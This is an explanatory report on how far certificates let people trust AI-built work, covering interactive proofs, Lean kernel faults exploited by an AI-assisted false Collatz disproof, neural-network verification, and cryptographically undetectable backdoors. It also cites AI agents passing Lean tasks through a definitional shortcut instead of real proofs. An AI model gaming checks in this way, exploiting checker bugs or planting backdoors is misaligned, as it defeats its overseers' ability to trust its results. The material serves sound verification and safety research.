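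1. The prover falsely claims that the total is 4. The checker asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The honest reply is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. To support the false total, the prover has to send something else, such as 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The false formula gives 11 and the honest one would give 6, so the prover now has to defend another false number.
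3. The checker asks for the expression at x = 5 as a formula in y, whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 must add up to 11. The honest formula is 5 − 4y, which gives only 6. The prover sends 5 + y.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 12. The checker works out the original expression directly, 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, and rejects the claim.

The two formulas in step 1 are different straight lines, which can cross at only one point. The checker would have missed the lie in that round only by picking x = 0. Longer formulas can produce curves instead of lines, but these also cross at only a limited number of points, and the checker chooses from a far larger range of numbers. With 100 variables, the checker needs 100 rounds instead of testing 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. A prover can use the same method to show that a formula has zero solutions, without sending a log of every case, though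 the prover may still have a gigantic amount of work to do.

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that this approach works for a much wider range of problems. His result, known as IP = PSPACE, is that two classes of yes-or-no problems are the same. IP contains the problems that a fast checker can settle by questioning a prover of unlimited power, and PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Working out who wins certain board games with perfect play is in PSPACE, so a weak checker could verify the answer from a prover it didn't trust.

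The PCP theorem, on probabilistically checkable proofs, removes the need for a conversation between maker and checker. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), if a computer can check a solution reasonably fast, the maker can rewrite that solution so that a checker learns something useful from just three randomly chosen bits. The rewriting spreads any error through the whole text, so a random sample has a fair chance of hitting it, and repeated samples raise that chance, as in Freivalds' test.

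The proof of this theorem is hard to check. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow, who helped invent the method in the previous example, admits to giving up on fully understanding the original proof. Fortnow writes that "sometimes you have to trust the authors" and others who have hopefully read the paper. Irit Dinur later found a simpler proof.

### What these checks require

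All of these methods need an exact claim. Cook once looked into formally verified software for preventing aircraft collisions and found that its guarantee assumed two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. The proof may have been flawless, but it didn't cover the way aircraft actually fly.

In an interactive proof, the checker also needs access to the inner structure of the claim. The checker in the example could ask what happens at x = 5 because it had a formula. A human judge can say whether a contract is fair, but can't judge a contract in which one clause has the value 5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false once a computation can consult a black box, such as human judgement, whose workings the checker can't inspect. They propose making two AIs argue against each other to address this.

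The checker's random choices have to stay secret until the maker has committed to an answer. A maker who knew that the checker would use the vector (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. A checker that reuses its random numbers, or draws them from a predictable source, may catch honest mistakes but give no protection against a capable maker.

The checker and the hardware it runs on also have to work correctly. A checker is easiest to trust when it is a short program that many people have read. Proof assistants such as Lean are larger and have had bugs. Cook argues that a false result would get through only if the AI's mistake happened to exploit an unknown bug, and that proving the wrong statement is a much more likely failure. This argument is reassuring about accidental errors, but less so about an AI that is searching for such a bug.

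### What depends on unproved assumptions

The checks described so far are valid without any unproved assumption about which problems are hard, but the belief that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one depends on such an assumption. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast, and NP is the class of those for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check reasonably fast. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if the two were equal, a computer could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal one. Certificates would still be valid, but users would have less need for an untrusted party to produce them, because they could find the answers themselves.

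Some practical systems rely more directly on computational hardness. For convenience, engineers often replace the exchange in an interactive proof with a single message, in which a cryptographic function generates the checker's "random" questions from the prover's earlier answers. This proof is convincing only if the prover can't break the cryptography, so the checker must again trust an assumption about the prover's abilities.

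Hardness assumptions can fail. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard form of the logic problem above, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it, with a proof in Lean. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains the consequences. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that the obvious way of finding k mutually connected points in a network is essentially the best possible. That argument no longer holds, although its conclusion could still be true. The algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and it leaves P versus NP open.

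Much of the case for hypotheses that certain problems have no faster algorithms is that many people have looked for one and failed. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), calls this worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". Researchers can demonstrate a faster algorithm if they find one, but they usually can't show that none exists. So when an AI reports that a task is too hard for any computer, the user should ask whether the claim rests on a proof or only on a long record of failed attempts.

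### Which AI-built products have certificates?

Mathematics is furthest ahead in producing results that can be checked this way. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", and Quanta Magazine reports that a formal check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result. A formal check can also justify accepting a proof before anyone understands it. OpenAI's model solved a problem in quantum computing that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, but he expected to need time to digest it.

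A correct proof about an algorithm may leave out what a user most wants to know. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main theorem tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input, so although the formal statement is correct, the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any real problem.

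| AI-built product | What a certificate would be | What it would leave open | Does one exist in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A formal proof that a program can check | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means | Yes, for many recent AI results |
| Optimised algorithm | A proof that its output is always right, and of how many steps it takes | Its speed on real machines and inputs | Yes, for some major results, but rarely for everyday code |
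| Translated program | A proof that it behaves like the original on every input | Bugs that were already in the original | For a few verified compilers, but seldom for AI translations |
| Chip design | A proof that the circuit matches a reference design | Errors in the reference, and manufacturing faults | Yes, routinely for parts of a chip |
| Trained model | A proof that its outputs stay within set limits for a defined range of inputs | Other inputs, and whether the limits describe good behaviour | Only for narrow properties, mostly of small models |
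| Experimental finding | None for the finding itself, though signed records can show that nobody altered the data later | Whether the instruments worked and the result would recur | No, so researchers repeat the experiment |
| Safety assessment | None for "safe" as a whole, though a proof could cover an exact part, such as which files a model can reach | Everything that nobody has stated exactly | Only for such parts |

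Even an exact claim about an experiment can take too much computation to check. Aaronson's *Updates!* discusses a Chinese experiment with 3,050 photons, which the researchers say performs a sampling task beyond any ordinary computer. Checking the outputs directly on an ordinary computer would take exponential time. If a quantum computer factored a large number instead, anyone could check the answer by multiplying the factors.

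In a safety assessment, a certificate can prove only properties that can be defined exactly. A developer could prove, for example, that a model has no access to the software that monitors it. But nobody has yet defined exactly what it means for a model not to mislead its users, so a certificate can't yet prove that it won't.

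## What must still be trusted when a proof checker accepts an AI's proof?

Mathematics has the exact definitions that safety assessments lack, so it is a good test of how far a certificate can reduce what people have to trust. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 175,187 machine-written files, with no paper to explain it. Hardly anyone could follow work on this scale before deciding whether to believe it, but readers could check any formal proofs that came with it using Lean, a programming language and proof assistant.

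### From a statement to the kernel

To use Lean, someone first writes a statement in its formal language. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) gives the example that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. A person or an AI model then writes instructions called tactics. In this example, one tactic combines the assumptions into a ≤ c, and a second finishes the proof by applying the rule that anything no greater than c is also no greater than c + 1. Lean uses the tactics to build a *proof term*, a single expression that records every step, and the kernel checks it.

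Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of data, and a proof as a value of that type. Just as a function that takes a number can't be given a piece of text, a rule that requires a proof of b ≤ c can't be given a proof of anything else. The kernel checks that each part of the proof term has the type required where it is used, and that the type of the whole term is the original statement.

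Most of Lean is therefore outside the trusted base. If a buggy tactic or the AI model produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject the proof term. The mathematician Terence Tao said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that making AI write in a formally verified language "in principle, solves most of the problem" of convincing but incorrect proofs.

Users still have to trust that:

- the formal statement, with all the definitions it uses, means what they think it means
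- the axioms are acceptable and Lean's logic is sound
- the kernel applies that logic correctly
- the compiler, the supporting software and the hardware run the kernel as written

How much we must assume about the logic depends on the theorem. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), if a theorem says that some calculation comes out a certain way for every number, we only need to assume that the logic never proves a contradiction. Other theorems need the stronger assumption that it proves only true statements.

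### Does the statement mean what people think it means?

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out tests for AI-generated Lean code in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper and whether the code compiles. According to the summary in *ProofVMM* (2026), he also asks whether Lean verified exactly the intended theorem and whether an independent kernel accepts the proof.

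It is easy to write a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

A mistake that makes a theorem impossible to prove does little damage, but one that makes it easier to prove is worse. For example, "Every even prime above 2 is a square" is true only because there are no such primes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2026 audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including statements whose conditions nothing can meet. It also cites a group of AI agents whose Lean work passed 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof.

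Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it can still be a lot. In November, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on over 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

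Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This argument has some force, though it sounds circular, because if the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would be missing from the theorem's list and the theorem would be false. A proof is much weaker evidence against a definition that lets in groups that don't belong, since that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

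A simpler question about OpenAI's manuscripts is whether the Lean code contains the paper's theorem at all. Around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. Buzzard also counts 290 theorems with Lean code and doesn't explain the difference. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives a third figure, 162, for the papers that OpenAI described as machine-verified by Lean. For about 38 of Buzzard's 290, the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

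None of these figures is the number of papers that have passed all of Buzzard's tests. Many of the papers had not been tested by mid-November, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

### Running the check

AI-built proofs can be too big to compile on an ordinary computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his machine ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This solved the memory problem, but it meant that the check of Anthropic's proof depended on trusting a computer supplied by Anthropic.

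A build that finishes without errors can also be misleading. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one tactic report success when the kernel had not checked any theorem. The Lean community has since released comparator, a tool that accepts only a conservative set of axioms and forbids some risky tactics. It can also compare the finished theorem with a separate copy of the statement.

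Axioms are the easiest part of the trusted base to inspect, because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. Most work in Lean uses the same three axioms. One of them allows picking an element from any nonempty collection. If an AI had assumed its conclusion as an axiom, the conclusion would appear in the list.

Some proofs openly add to the list of things that must be trusted. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) contains calculations too large to run comfortably in the kernel, so 25 small compiled programs do them instead. Two extra axioms record that the proof relies on Lean's compiler. This is reasonable if readers notice it, but it makes the trusted base much larger. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that bugs in compiled code have led Lean to accept proofs of False, a statement that is never true. Anything follows from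 False, so a checker that accepts a proof of it can accept any theorem.

The security firm Trail of Bits found a fault in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review. The fault was outside the kernel, in a low-level function for cutting up text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical short proof as checked.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

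The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

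The disproof used a fault in the official kernel, a missing check in its code and not an error in its logic. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day (Lean, 2026). Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the fault, because an earlier stage of Lean would have caught the problem, but comparator didn't protect against someone deliberately exploiting it.

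nanoda had the check that the official kernel lacked. It failed because it lacked a different one, according to the developers' account, which skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's fault, and a fix came out a week before anyone reported the official kernel's. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

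It is unclear how one proof came to fit both gaps. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Either way, Cook's reassurance about accidental errors doesn't cover a proof built to fit both gaps.

AI-assisted searches turned up other kernel faults that year. Patrick Hulin had found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's release notes of 22 July describe the fix. Lean's August release fixed several more. In September, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, two in the kernel and one in the software beneath it. All three needed deliberately constructed input, so according to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, they matter mainly for proofs from untrusted sources. Much AI-generated mathematics comes from such sources.

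Other proof assistants have the same problem. Researchers using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven faults in the kernel of Rocq, formerly called Coq. Lawrence Paulson notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic) that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### A verified program on a faulty base

The software beneath a proof can fail even when the proof is good. Ten AI agents built a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems says that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (A program that copied the data unchanged would satisfy this theorem too.)

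*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. To hide the verification, the author removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent. The agent ran more than 105 million tests on deliberately strange inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code, which is impressive for software of this kind.

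But the agent found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. It also found a way to crash the program's archive-file reader, which nobody had verified. The theorems were still correct, but they covered less than a user might assume when told the program was "verified". Lean's official kernel depends on the same runtime, and one of the three September faults was in that runtime.

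### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a version of this complaint in a 1979 paper, long before Lean existed. They argued against formal program verification on the grounds that proof is a social process. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising, generalising and reusing its proof, and a long formal proof that nobody reads goes through none of this.

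In 2026 they apply the argument to OpenAI's manuscripts and conclude that the "infinite regress remains unbroken". They say that a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the AI's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the particular version of Lean and the people who wrote the kernel. They add the compiler and operating system to this list, citing Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that software tools can hide faults from anyone who reads the code.

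The AI's reasoning doesn't belong on that list, because the kernel should reject an invalid proof however the AI arrived at it. The translation must be trusted for the statement, but not for the proof steps that follow. The other items belong on the list, and DeMillo and Lipton are right that Lean's old promise of "absolute correctness" was too strong.

Some of DeMillo and Lipton's evidence is weaker than they suggest. They treat OpenAI's withdrawal of several manuscripts as a sign that the whole process is fragile, but Buzzard notes that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. Those papers are better evidence for formal checking than against it. They also expect formal provers always to report failure on truly interesting theorems, but the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs have already contradicted this.

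According to the developers, nanoda's failure in July involved unrelated bugs in the two kernels, not the "shared architectural blind spots" it has been blamed on. The distinction matters because adding another separately written kernel protects well against unrelated bugs, but does little against a fault that all the kernels share.

Checkers do share some faults, though, and DeMillo and Lipton could have chosen better examples. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same July fault as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. And nanoda accepted a bogus proof based on one of the faults Selsam reported in September.

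Their point about definitions is stronger. According to Leonhard Euler's formula, the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2. This is true of a cube, which has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, but not of a solid shaped like a picture frame, where the total is 0, or a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, where it is 4. Euler had no definition that excluded such solids, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on one. A proof checker would not have helped them find the right definition, though a failed proof might have shown sooner that something was wrong.

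They also argue that an unreadable proof is nearly useless, because mathematicians learn from it only that the theorem is true. This is a serious loss for mathematics as a whole, but knowing that the theorem is true may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether an AI's result is correct.

### More kernels, public tests and verified checkers

Lean's developers have responded to the faults partly by encouraging more kernels. According to a June presentation (Lean, 2026), disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. In late November, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, listed 36 checkers, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. Some of the 36 are variants of others. Anyone can submit a checker or a new test.

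The site's downloadable tests include 140 valid proofs and 97 invalid ones. The official kernel and nanoda reject every invalid proof, but several newer checkers still accept a few. These results are useful, but tests for known faults provide weaker evidence about faults nobody has found yet. The checkers are also less independent than their number suggests. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* states that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

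J. L. Nielsen objected that the Riemann proof was empty because a condition meant to describe some geometry was defined simply as "True", so anything satisfied it. Schiller (2026) spent 52 hours compiling the files and concluded in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* that Nielsen was right about the definition but wrong that it made the proof empty. A valid proof can contain pointless steps. The final theorem has no geometric condition, and it uses the standard definition of the Riemann hypothesis and the usual three axioms.

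The files use a version of Lean that predates the September fixes. This is less worrying because Schiller cites reports that several independent kernels also accepted the proof. Schiller also searched the files for common ways of bypassing the kernel and found none. He describes the proof's status as "accepted by the Lean 4.33.1 kernel, not understood". The proof involves about 1.48 million theorems, definitions and other items, and nobody has yet identified the mathematics that makes it work.

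Another response is to verify the checker itself. Candle is a version of HOL Light, an older proof assistant with a simpler logic than Lean's. Its developers used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Candle's machine code produces only theorems that are valid in that logic. Users therefore don't have to trust Candle's source code or compiler. They still have to trust HOL4's kernel, the mathematical description of the processor, and the processor itself. They also have to trust the logic, because a logic can prove its own soundness only within strict limits.

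Candle is practical, but it can't check Lean proofs directly, and AI companies have published most of their recent formal results in Lean. The lean4lean project also includes work on the theory of Lean's logic, which a verified Lean checker would need.

### How a kernel differs from an opaque model

Each of these measures adds more software to trust, as DeMillo and Lipton could point out, but trusting a kernel is quite different from trusting an AI reviewer that nobody can inspect.

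An error in a kernel can be demonstrated beyond dispute. Once Gopinathan had a small proof of False, anyone with the affected version could run it and see that the kernel was wrong. Developers could then find and repair the faulty code. By contrast, if a reviewer model approves a bad program, people may disagree about whether the flaw is serious, and the model's developers may not be able to tell which part of the model caused the mistake. Retraining the model may fix that mistake but introduce others.

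People can also recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. The official kernel checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 34 minutes, and the fastest kernel in the Arena does so in about one minute, so a newly discovered fault doesn't have to leave lasting doubt about everything the old kernel accepted. DeMillo and Lipton fear that one hidden flaw could spread through a huge body of mathematics, but they give too little weight to how quickly people can recheck that mathematics.

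Other differences are only of degree. Most people who rely on Lean have never read its kernel and couldn't judge it if they did, so they depend on the few who can. Public scrutiny also works only if people report the faults they find. Selsam did, but the internal models that found the September faults weren't available to outsiders, who might not have found them as quickly.

For AI-built proofs, much of the social process that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis described in 1979 has moved from reading the argument to reading definitions and attacking checkers. AI can help with the attacks, and a successful one is easy to confirm. Errors in definitions are harder to detect. If Axiom's library describes a sporadic group too loosely, that error won't lead any kernel to accept a proof of False or cause two kernels to give different results, so someone who knows the group has to read the definition to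 find the mistake.

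## Can a trained AI model's behaviour be certified?

A proof checker needs an exact statement to check, and such statements are hard to write for a trained model. The model is a neural network, a long calculation that uses millions or billions of numbers, called weights, to turn input numbers into output numbers. Training determines the weights automatically. A specification must define which inputs it covers and which outputs are acceptable for them.

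Certification is possible for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, so engineers can require that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Nobody can yet write a similar requirement for a language model's honesty that covers every text it might receive.

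Even with an exact specification, the proof may be too long. Programmers build software from parts with known purposes, so a proof can deal with one part at a time, but training doesn't identify what each part of a network does. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that sees only a model's outputs may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs that are just ten items long. A verifier that also reads the weights can do better, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Tools for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete. They should never prove a false claim, but they fail to prove some true ones.

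### Bounding the output for small changes

Today's tools can prove mostly that small changes to an input won't change a network's answer. The main technique, bound propagation, passes a range of inputs through the network at once.

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, two neurons and one output:

- p = max(0, a + b)
- q = max(0, a − b)
- y = p − q

Suppose the network reports a stop sign whenever y is positive. For a = 2 and b = 1, the neurons give 3 and 1, so y = 2. We want to know whether the network still reports a stop sign if each input changes by up to 0.5.

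The simplest method tracks only the range of each number. Here a lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and b between 0.5 and 1.5. So p lies between 2 and 4, q between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 4. Because y's range starts at exactly 0, the method just fails to prove that y is positive. It got that lower limit by combining the smallest p, which requires a = 1.5, with the largest q, which requires a = 2.5, but a can't have both values at once.

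Better tools keep track of formulas. Neither a + b nor a − b can be negative in these ranges, so p = a + b, q = a − b and y = 2b. Since b is at least 0.5, y is at least 1, which proves the claim.

If the inputs can change by up to 0.8, a − b may be negative, so the tool has to check two cases. When a − b is zero or more, y = 2b, which is at least 0.4. When a − b is negative, q = 0 and y = a + b, which is at least 1.4. The claim still holds, but each neuron that can switch in this way may double the number of cases, so fifty of them could produce more than a quadrillion.

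### How large a network can tools verify?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks of very different sizes. The largest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties specified for this network. Each property is that an image keeps its label when someone slightly alters one pixel, several pixels or all of them.

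One benchmark in the competition used two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 parameters each, because transformers are hard to verify. Each property covered changes of one step out of 255 in pixel brightness, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties in the time allowed. Leading language models are many thousands of times larger, and their users can change the whole input.

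Developers can train a network to be easier to certify, but it then tends to be less accurate. One such classifier in the competition, which sorted small images into ten categories, labelled 57% of them correctly. It was provably right under changes of up to eight brightness steps for only 35% of the images.

Verification is still useful where someone can write the specification. For ACAS Xu, the three best tools settled all 186 questions, finding that the required property held in 139 and failed in 47.

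The competition also shows that users have to trust the verifier when it reports a proof. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, which the organisers can run, but a tool that reports a proof doesn't have to supply anything. ACT, which finished tenth, reported that all 200 transformer properties held, and it received full marks because no other tool produced a counterexample. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. On other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ACT for ten results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers, or it may have reported that properties held when they didn't.

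The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a checker of AI that its developers built in two months with an AI, Claude Code. It had no penalties in the main track, even on a benchmark with known answers and another with deliberately hidden counterexamples. This is good evidence that its results are correct, but a proof that a separate program could check would be better, and the organisers hope eventually to require one. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built a checker for proofs from Marabou, another network verifier. Their checker uses Farkas' lemma, which says that a list of multipliers, like those in the bakery example, can show that a set of limits contradict one another.

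### Proofs that use an explanation

Bound propagation mostly covers inputs close to a chosen example. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues wanted to prove how accurate a model is over all its inputs. They reverse-engineered how the model does its task, an approach called mechanistic interpretability, and used what they learned to shorten the proof.

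Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and it would be infeasible for much longer inputs.

The researchers found a simple mechanism inside the models. A model pays more attention to larger numbers, then copies the number that gets the most. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

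The researchers used the models' structure to show that if a model correctly handles certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also correctly handle related inputs with four. A proof based on this took about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than the exhaustive proof, and guaranteed 95% accuracy on average. Proofs that used the whole explanation took only about two million operations, and the best of these guaranteed about 70%. Without a step that relied on knowing which parts of the calculation barely vary, the guarantee fell to 35%.

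The guarantees are lower than the true accuracy because a proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

Gross and colleagues also measured understanding directly, by counting how many numbers someone would still need to describe a model's behaviour after accepting the explanation. The exhaustive proof left about a billion numbers, the 95% proof about 16,000, and the shortest proofs between 4,000 and 8,000. They call the link between understanding and proof length suggestive, which seems right given that the evidence comes from one toy task.

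The method matters for circular trust because its proofs don't assume that the explanation is correct. Each proof combines a calculation with a general theorem that the calculation, when run on the weights of any model of this type, never overestimates that model's accuracy. The explanation only guides the choice of calculation. If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy will probably be low, perhaps too low to be useful, but the guarantee will still be true.

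It therefore doesn't matter who supplied the explanation. Even if a careless or dishonest AI proposed it, a person could check its value by running the calculation. That person would need to trust only the theorem, the computer and the specification. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works. An explanation in ordinary language can't be checked this way unless someone can turn it into a calculation.

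The main obstacle to certifying larger models is that small errors add up. Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a model separately, and each simplification was accurate. But they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high and the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice.

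Later work covers only parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about a single input to all inputs in a small neighbourhood around it. Its results for GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, cover only attention in the first two of 12 layers and were tested on five sample inputs, so they are far from guaranteeing what the model will write.

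### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group that works on AI safety theory, wants to avoid the worst-case assumption. It studies heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. These arguments give an estimate instead of a guarantee, and new information can overturn that estimate.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, provided that an algorithm can use it to predict the network's behaviour. The group conjectures that such an algorithm can always estimate a quantity at least as well as running the network on random inputs, and calls this the "matching sampling principle".

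For example, suppose a and b in the two-neuron network are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Then a + b and a − b have the same distribution, so we can tell without running the network that p and q have the same average and that the average of y is zero.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do something similar for larger networks. Their algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates averages, variances and more detailed statistics layer by layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its squared error was about 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

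The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, it estimated the probability of events that happen about once in 570,000 runs to within 30%. Ordinary testing with that many samples would almost certainly not produce such an event. A method like this could help estimate how often a model does something dangerous.

But these networks had random weights, and the researchers' guarantees don't extend to trained ones. Wu and colleagues expect that making estimates for trained networks, and for networks chosen to defeat the estimate, will require information about how the weights were produced. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director calls its plan to explain networks and detect misalignment "an ambitious bet".

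### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about models that sort inputs into categories. Both results assume that certain cryptographic problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve, an assumption nobody has proved.

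Goldwasser and colleagues proved that whoever trains a model can add a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find by testing the model's answers. They also proved that a backdoor can be infeasible to find even for people who can inspect the weights and the training data, but only for specific learning methods that use random features, not for models like today's chatbots.

The second result also limits verifiers. The backdoored model can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though a slight change to any input can alter its answer. If a fast, sound verifier could certify the robust model, it would distinguish the two, which the proof rules out. For such models, a sound verifier must be slow or fail to certify some robust models.

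*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes these constructions from backdoors that an attacker plants by corrupting training data. The impossibility result does not imply that every backdoor is undetectable.

Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). Suppose a model is meant to triple its input and almost always does, but returns 99 for the input 10. The user can split 10 at random, say into 4 and 6, and add the model's answers for those, 12 and 18, to get the correct answer, 30. The attacker can't predict the split, so the user can repeat this with other splits and take the most common answer.

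This protects the user without anyone inspecting the model, but it works only if the right answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Nobody knows of one for questions such as whether a piece of code is safe.

### Proofs that a computation was carried out

Some certificates cover how someone trained or ran a model, rather than how well it behaves. A user who pays for a large model may want to know that the provider didn't substitute a cheaper one. As *zkComposer* (2026) explains, the provider could reveal the weights and let the user repeat the calculation, but many providers keep their weights secret. A cryptographic proof of inference can show that a specific model produced the output from the user's input, without revealing the weights.

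Such proofs are still slow to produce. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that one system proved the output of a model with 13 billion parameters, and that another took 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 8 billion. At that rate, a 130-token answer would take more than five hours to prove. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered these proofs as a product.

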